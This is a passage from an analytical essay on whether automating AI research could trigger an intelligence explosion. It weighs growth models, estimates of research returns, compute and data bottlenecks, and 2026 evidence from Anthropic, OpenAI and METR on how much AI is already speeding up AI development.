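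Thorstad's most interesting objection is that even large improvements may add little intelligence. Neil Thompson and colleagues surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that in each, exponential increases in computing power had produced roughly linear improvements in performance. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than the resources behind it, an intelligence explosion would require those resources to grow even faster.

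A blog post from Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) shows how much diminishing returns could slow self-improvement. If a machine's rate of self-improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, squaring its intelligence only doubles the rate. Its intelligence after a long time T then grows like T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but says that nobody can be sure.

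Chess is an ambiguous example, though, because players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether performance looks linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the scale used. The growth model depends on how much research a better system gets done, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts measure.

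The loop can also work through more copies of the same AI researcher, without any rise in intelligence, and Thorstad's argument about intelligence does not apply there. The argument is stronger when the gains come from training more capable systems. In that case, however, Chan and colleagues note that their assumption of a proportionate gain in the workforce might be too cautious, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

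### What remains of the philosophers' arguments

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single case, a comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad notes that the comparison also conflates intelligence with skill at designing machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Rephrasing the thesis purely in terms of design skill doesn't fix the example, because it is doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything, and it isn't obvious that the difference in design skill between Turing and an average person was small. Thorstad's criticism undermines Chalmers's evidence but doesn't show that the thesis is false.

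Thorstad is equally critical of Bostrom's reasons for expecting further gains to stay easy. Bostrom suggests that developers might simplify a digital copy of a human brain, train a system on far more text or move it to better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these steps are plausible but sees no evidence that the gains would be large and lasting enough for an explosion. People already have the Library of Congress, for example, and its contents have helped them only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this only restates the hope behind the hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

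The mathematics of Bostrom's 18-month example is more contentious. Thorstad reads Bostrom as letting difficulty fall in inverse proportion to intelligence, rather than holding it constant. Constant difficulty would give much the same curve if effort rose with the square of intelligence. Bostrom justified the assumption with Moore's law, supposing that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while the effort behind it stays roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold, and that doubling a computer's capacity does not double its intelligence.

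The eighteen-fold rise does little to weaken Bostrom's model, because difficulty in his formula is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose eighteen-fold, but the number of transistors that each year's progress added to a chip rose about two-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's other correction matters more. If intelligence lags far behind hardware, the history of hardware is poor evidence about how hard it is to increase intelligence. Bostrom's example therefore loses its empirical support, and the case for an explosion has to rest on measurements of AI research itself.

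### Measuring r in AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried to supply those measurements in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research output using estimates of how quickly algorithms had become more efficient, and research input by counting the papers published in each field, as a stand-in for the number of researchers.

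They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not a year-by-year record, so many combinations of λ and β fitted the data. They therefore used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data best. It produces a central estimate and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

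| Field | 90% interval for r | The same interval divided by three, to allow for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 | 0.24 to 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380 to 2.708 | 0.13 to 0.90 |
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 | 0.36 to 1.07 |

The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values both below and above 1. At 0.380, each doubling of software quality would take about six times as much work as the one before, so progress would soon become very slow. At 2.708, each doubling would take only 1.3 times as much. The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, though its lower end is barely above it.

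The last column shows how fragile even that result is. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as labour, and both grew over the years the data cover. In a software-driven explosion, only labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If extra labour can partly make up for missing compute, as a standard economic formula assumes, r has to be cut to a third of its measured value. That puts all their central estimates below 1. Dividing the intervals by three as well leaves only the very top of the range for language models above that threshold.

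So the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite, and their tenfold acceleration in 17 months, apply only if a fixed stock of compute would not hold research back. If it held research back as much as this formula implies, their average values of λ and β would still make software improve by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth rate would keep falling.

Ho and Whitfill also tried to avoid counting papers, by using growth rates for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Over that period, the company's spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the training of language models became about three times as efficient each year. With compute weighted at two-thirds and labour at one-third, these figures give an r just below 1, even before any correction for fixed compute. The method assumes that software improved at a constant rate, but progress may have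 accelerated with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step.

### Which way might the estimates be wrong?

The most worrying source of error inflates estimates of r. Compute grew very quickly in the same years as software improved, and some software improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings relatively small gains unless developers train with a lot of compute. Some of the progress attributed to research may therefore have depended on growth in compute. Chan and colleagues warn that with a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

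Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. They leave out later training and better ways of connecting models to tools, both of which have made AI systems much more useful. If researchers achieved more than these estimates count, the returns to their work were higher.

Counting papers could mislead in either direction. Language models commonly use "residual connections", for example, which owe much to work on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind these models. But adding every vision paper would include much irrelevant work. The figures for OpenAI also leave out the academic research that the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this omission makes r look too low, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's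 own. Including it would mean that slower growth in effort had produced the same progress. But they concede that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful, because nobody knows in advance whether they will work at the largest scale.

Nobody can say how far these errors cancel out, and the evidence is too weak to show whether diminishing returns rule out an explosion. A more careful statistical analysis of the same papers and growth rates would probably not help much, which is why Ho and Whitfill call for experiments.

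One experiment Ho and Whitfill propose would randomly assign different compute budgets to research teams and compare how much each team improves the software. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well as the others, the two-thirds weight on compute would be too high. Another would take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones, to find out whether small experiments can guide large-scale training. A third would use controlled training runs to measure how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from better data. If data explained most of it, Ho and Whitfill would think a software-driven explosion less likely, though they note that AI systems can also help to improve data.

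Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. These figures would cost little to collect and would replace some of the guesswork about OpenAI's budget. Testing whether an improvement works at the scale of the leading models is harder, because a team needs enough compute to train a model that large, and only a few companies have it.

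## Would computing power, slow experiments or human tasks hold it back?

Even if improvements stay easy enough to find, AI researchers need more than their own labour to find them. Millions of them might achieve little while waiting for chips, a person's decision or a training run to finish. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name five inputs whose shortage could weaken the self-improvement loop: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training, and data. A shortage does less harm if the other inputs can make up for it.

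### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. A delivery company short of vans can use cargo bikes, which are substitutes for vans. Hiring more drivers won't help, because drivers and vans are complements.

Labour and compute could be substitutes or complements in AI research. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and drop weak ideas before testing them, so labour can replace some compute. But they still have to test the remaining ideas, which requires compute.

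The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company minimising its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1. The table applies the standard formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, to a company whose AI workforce grows while its stock of chips stays fixed.

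| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from four AI companies. Their 27 observations, one for each company and year, cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They compared compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used much more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the model, these figures give a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

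The other version counts experiments instead of raw processing. A technique that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

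The answer reverses because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute rather than staff. If they were buying something that was getting cheaper, they were substituting it for labour. But the cost of one experiment near the scale of the largest models rose faster than wages, and companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

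This difference changes what the growth model predicts. If σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be multiplied by labour's share of research input, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If σ is below 1, lasting acceleration requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers.

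Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version that counts large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of those experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be "badly wrong". The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. Instead, doing so lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. The raw-compute σ also fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

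Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

The best reply is that small experiments can be informative about large models. Developers already use scaling laws to predict a large model's performance from the results of much smaller ones. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training run were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. That would speed up research once, but for experiments to stop being a bottleneck altogether, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues add that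 AI researchers might find approaches that depend less on compute, or improvements they can work out without experiments.

### One slow step

Tasks that only people can do could limit the pace in a similar way. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days of the work almost instantly. The project still takes ten days, because people have to do the rest. Making the AI even faster saves almost no time, so research can become at most ten times as fast. If people have to do only one day's work, the maximum is a hundred times. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) therefore includes the strength of a research field's bottlenecks when estimating AI's effect on it, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

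The last human task in AI research might be judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Full automation by definition leaves no human tasks, so this objection is about how long they will last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models technical progress as both increasing the research that AI can do with a given amount of compute and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example of the 100-day project, the second effect is the one that matters. If AI takes over half of the remaining human work, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to twenty.

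A company can also keep people involved without slowing the loop much. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calls the fraction of a potential gain that makes it through development into the next system "operational closure". A company with many human reviewers can have high closure if they check and adopt AI-written improvements efficiently, while a highly automated company can have low closure if most of its AI systems' work fails testing. But human reviewers may not be able to keep up if the number of proposals grows from a hundred a week to a hundred thousand.

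*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, is the most detailed treatment of these bottlenecks. It models software research, hardware research and the wider economy together, with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, an advance in one field makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, can run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

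In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that AI would reach the threshold by taking over only 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in producing ordinary goods and services, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware. In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

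However, both the 13% and the six years are calculated on the assumption that there are no bottlenecks. The formula behind them sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1, so enough AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, and the growth due to AI would trail off. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, though they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset these diminishing returns. But as Chan and colleagues point out, there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

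"Explosive" here means that quantities such as output and automated research labour go to infinity in finite time. Davidson and colleagues note that this could take many decades close to the threshold, so the result is weak evidence about whether years of AI progress could fit into months. It does show that a shortage of chips at the start need not be permanent, because a company or country that profits from AI can build more of them.

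### How long does each round take?

Research can also be slow because some steps have to follow others. The standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual empirical case for one weaker than it looks.

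Ord examined a related limit, the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. Many models of an intelligence explosion reduce to an equation of the form

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the capability or efficiency of AI and k is a constant. Ord calls the exponent r, but it is a different quantity from the returns to research effort, so p is a safer name. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, p equals 1 + λ − β. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite.

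This equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a better system before it can contribute. If every round takes six months, only twenty rounds fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end, however large the gains are. The same reasoning rules out a vertical asymptote whenever rounds have a minimum length above zero, even if that minimum is only a day.

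Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when A grows without bound and the total length of all the rounds is finite. The total is finite in Solomonoff's example because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they also become as short as anyone likes, but their total length grows without limit. A fixed gain in each round is enough to make A grow without bound. The explosion to infinity therefore depends on the rounds getting shorter fast enough, and ever larger gains cannot substitute for this.

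Ord also describes a kind of growth that lies between exponential growth and growth towards an asymptote:

dA/dt = A log A

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is log A. This rate keeps rising as A grows and eventually exceeds any fixed rate, so A overtakes every exponential. But A never becomes infinite on any date. If L is log A, then the rate of change of L is (dA/dt)/A, which equals L, so L grows exponentially. L is therefore finite at every moment, and so is A. The full solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value.

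Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. Under ordinary exponential growth, with dA/dt = A, it would reach only about 40 by time 3. With dA/dt = A², it would reach infinity at time ½.

Ord suggests that such growth might arise if each AI researcher contributes more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Even slightly diminishing returns could upset this balance. But when rounds take time, Ord finds that growth faster than any exponential, yet without an asymptote, becomes the normal form of an explosion.

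The most important slow step today is probably the training run, which can take three months or more for a leading model. Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this delay, which are to keep training the same model instead of starting again, and to use more efficient training methods so that a new model reaches a given level of capability sooner. It is unclear how much either would help. Some improvements, such as changes to the software that connects a model to its tools, take only seconds to put into use, but Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

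Extra researchers can't fully compensate for a long cycle. In Burtsev's model, a "recursive reproduction number" measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above 1, a small gain in research ability leads to larger gains in later cycles. The gain can't grow by more than this factor per cycle, however much research AI systems do. If the number is 1.5, the gain can grow at most about fivefold in a year with three-month cycles, but only 1.5-fold with one-year cycles.

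### Limits on data and limits of physics

Data could also run short. AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply will probably grow too slowly for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. Experts can write examples for models to learn from, but they may struggle to do so once the models outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, companies have found a way around this shortage. Models attempt problems, a computer checks the answers, and the models learn from their successes and failures. Much AI research offers similar feedback, because an AI system can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Biology is harder because researchers have to wait for living cells to grow or react. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Anson Ho and others arguing that most algorithmic progress has helped models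 learn more from the same data. If that continues, better algorithms would relieve the shortage.

A lack of data therefore seems more likely to make an explosion uneven than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI systems without improving much at other valuable work. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency, arguing that even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks with no clear way to rate the answers.

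Physical limits will eventually end any explosion, since even the solar system has only so much energy. But Ord warns that AI could stop improving before it reached the ultimate limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, as may the best possible neural network compared with the best possible algorithm. Progress could level off at any of these points, or earlier. A new kind of chip or algorithm might then restart it, but might not arrive quickly.

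Ord thinks an explosion might pass through several phases. First, AI would speed up each round from human speed towards machine speed, and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue exponentially, at a much faster rate than before the explosion. Finally, it would level off as AI approached a limit.

### Infinite growth and a few fast years

A minimum generation time or a physical ceiling on capability would rule out infinite growth, as would a human task that research requires and AI can never take over. But these limits don't settle whether a government might face several years of AI progress within one year. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

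An obstacle must take effect early to prevent a short burst of this kind. A useful test is whether it would prevent three years of overall AI progress from happening in one year. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, with a fixed stock of chips, such progress would require software to improve at six times its recent pace.

| Obstacle | When it would prevent three years of progress in one year |
|---|---|
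| Compute for experiments | A much larger AI workforce could not make software research six times as fast with the same chips |
| Human tasks | People still had to do more than a sixth of the work, at their present speed |
| Three-month training runs | Each of the year's four rounds brought less than nine months' worth of progress |
| Data | AI systems lacked the feedback they needed to improve at AI research itself |
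| Physical and algorithmic limits | Less than three years' worth of progress remained |

There is little reason to think the limits of technology are so close. Davidson and Houlden guessed these limits were 6 to 16 years of progress away. Three-month training runs would make a burst harder, but companies can improve a model between runs. Allowing for retraining barely changed Davidson and Houlden's estimate. Tasks that still need humans could easily prevent a burst while AI does only part of the research, but they matter less as companies approach full automation.

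Compute for experiments is the most serious obstacle, because it could hold research back even after full automation. If σ is 0.5, an unlimited AI workforce would at most double research effort in the example with equal weights, which is far too little. If σ is 0.9, labour and compute are still complements and infinite growth is still impossible, but a thousandfold increase in labour would raise effort 17-fold. That might be enough to fit three years of progress into one, even with some duplicated work. Whitfill and Wu's main estimates of σ, 2.58 and roughly zero, are on either side of this range.

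## Has AI already begun to speed up AI research?

Estimates of how far labour can replace compute rely mostly on data from years when people did nearly all AI research. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of this work their AI systems now do. Some measure the amount of code, others the number of finished tasks, and a few track how quickly new models improve. They suggest very different amounts of change, partly because AI can do much of the work without speeding up the whole process much.

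### What Anthropic and OpenAI counted

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company approved for its codebase, up from the low single digits in January 2025. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools.

Each engineer also produces far more code. The amount of code engineers merged per day barely changed from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

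A better guide to automation is how much work AI completes without detailed instructions. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But if AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 35% faster.

Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

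Judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers took an unhelpful detour, and asked models to propose the next step without seeing what came later. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's proposal to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But for 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

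OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, finish researchers' tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

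Failure rates like these compound over a long project. If an agent working alone has a 46% chance of succeeding at each task, and the outcomes are independent, it will complete three tasks in a row about one time in ten. People therefore still have to step in. In an earlier report in the series, from September, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

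### Seven months, four months or three?

The best-known measure of AI's ability to work alone comes from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR times how long people take to complete a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially, but writers quote doubling times ranging from three to seven months.

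The estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. Its update found a faster trend among models released from 2024 onwards, which *METR Time Horizons* puts at a doubling about every 3.5 months. Anthropic uses four months, and Chan and colleagues use three. The choice makes a large difference to projections, as the last column of the table shows by extending each trend to mid-2028 from Anthropic's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

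| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth per year | Task length in mid-2028, in full-time human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend | 3.3 times | 1 month |
| 4 months | Anthropic, for recent progress | 8 times | 8 months |
| 3.5 months | *METR Time Horizons*, for models since 2024 | 11 times | 15 months |
| 3 months | Chan and colleagues, for progress since 2024 | 16 times | 3 years |

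The doubling time can easily shift, as three models that Anthropic lists show. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours. The implied doubling time is 2.7 months in the first year, 4 months in the second and 3.2 months over both. Three models are too few to show that growth slowed, but they also don't show it speeding up.

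METR found that Mythos Preview could complete half of tasks that take a person 16 hours, and perhaps longer ones. This was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The tasks also have clearer goals than most research, so a model that does this well on them may still be unable to do two days of a researcher's job.

Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Progress had therefore already sped up once because people found a productive new method, at a time when AI wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code.

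### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Code is only one of the things that go into research. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold rise in code would speed up a researcher who had previously spent half the working day coding. In the simplest economic model, the speed-up is

M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the growth model.) Other standard assumptions give between 2.3 and 2.9. All of these figures assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI helps with nothing except code, so the true speed-up could be lower or higher.

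The result also depends heavily on how much of the researcher's time originally went to coding. If it had been only a quarter, the same formula would give a speed-up of only 1.7 times for eight times as much code.

Extra code can also pile up in queues. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as engineers merge more code. At OpenAI, experiments may be another bottleneck. The September report showed a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, though the company also had much more compute than a year before. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, later pointed out that in OpenAI's November charts the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, while researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain this, but so could researchers choosing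 their experiments more carefully, and the charts don't show which explanation is right.

Researchers report larger gains from AI than these calculations show. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

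### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

Measuring how quickly models improve avoids the problem of counting code. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

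The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

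The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that the data also fit a single jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Such a jump might never recur, but even on this reading, progress since the jump has been considerably faster than before.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,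 saying it could help other developers.

Anthropic's public risk report in August was more cautious, describing a considerable gain in research speed from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

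### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace would now require AI to make researchers about ten times as fast.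 Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Others put the requirement much lower or much higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of researchers would double progress. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the gain it was then observing, or roughly fortyfold given the fourfold gain its staff reported. The three estimates differ by a factor of eight, even though they all concern the same few companies in the same year. If Anthropic's estimate is right, AI could not have doubled progress by October unless researchers had become far more productive than they believe.

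### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

A company can progress twice as fast as before and still be far from an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", the point at which AI could keep speeding up its own progress even if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute stopped growing. If a company past this point froze its hiring and its stock of chips, each improvement in its models would still add enough to research to make the next period faster than the last. A company that had not reached it might still get a great deal of help from its AI systems, but its progress would not keep accelerating after the freeze.

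Chan and colleagues, citing this work, conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They treat reaching the threshold as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, but it isn't sufficient, because acceleration could begin and then fade.

The estimate of the distance to the threshold is weak. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe its calibration as very loose and "meant to be a first draft". They are least sure how much more capable models speed up algorithmic progress, which is also the relationship that matters most. They don't find the evidence for any single obstacle overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

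Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses METR's assessment to examine each link in the loop. More capable models add research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces more capable models. The evidence is strongest for the link from models to labour, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful work. It is weaker for the link from labour to effort. A doubling of progress rules out the view that a shortage of compute already stops extra labour from helping, but a shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson therefore treats METR's report as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

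That reading seems right. Anthropic's compute was not held fixed while METR measured the company's progress, so nobody has yet observed the loop running on software alone.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The most detailed recent argument on the other side is Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, accepts that AI already helps improve AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other field. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

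In the simplest version of such a loop, a strength of 1 means that each gain leads to another of the same size. Naam's estimate then corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, an initial gain of 100 leads to another 20, then 4, then 0.8, and the total approaches 125. AI would therefore add a quarter to the progress that people and chips produced, or only a ninth at a strength of 0.1.

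Naam argues that there are no signs of acceleration, and reads OpenAI's data as showing that the feedback loop is weak. This case assumes that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive AI statistics bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. It also assumes that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

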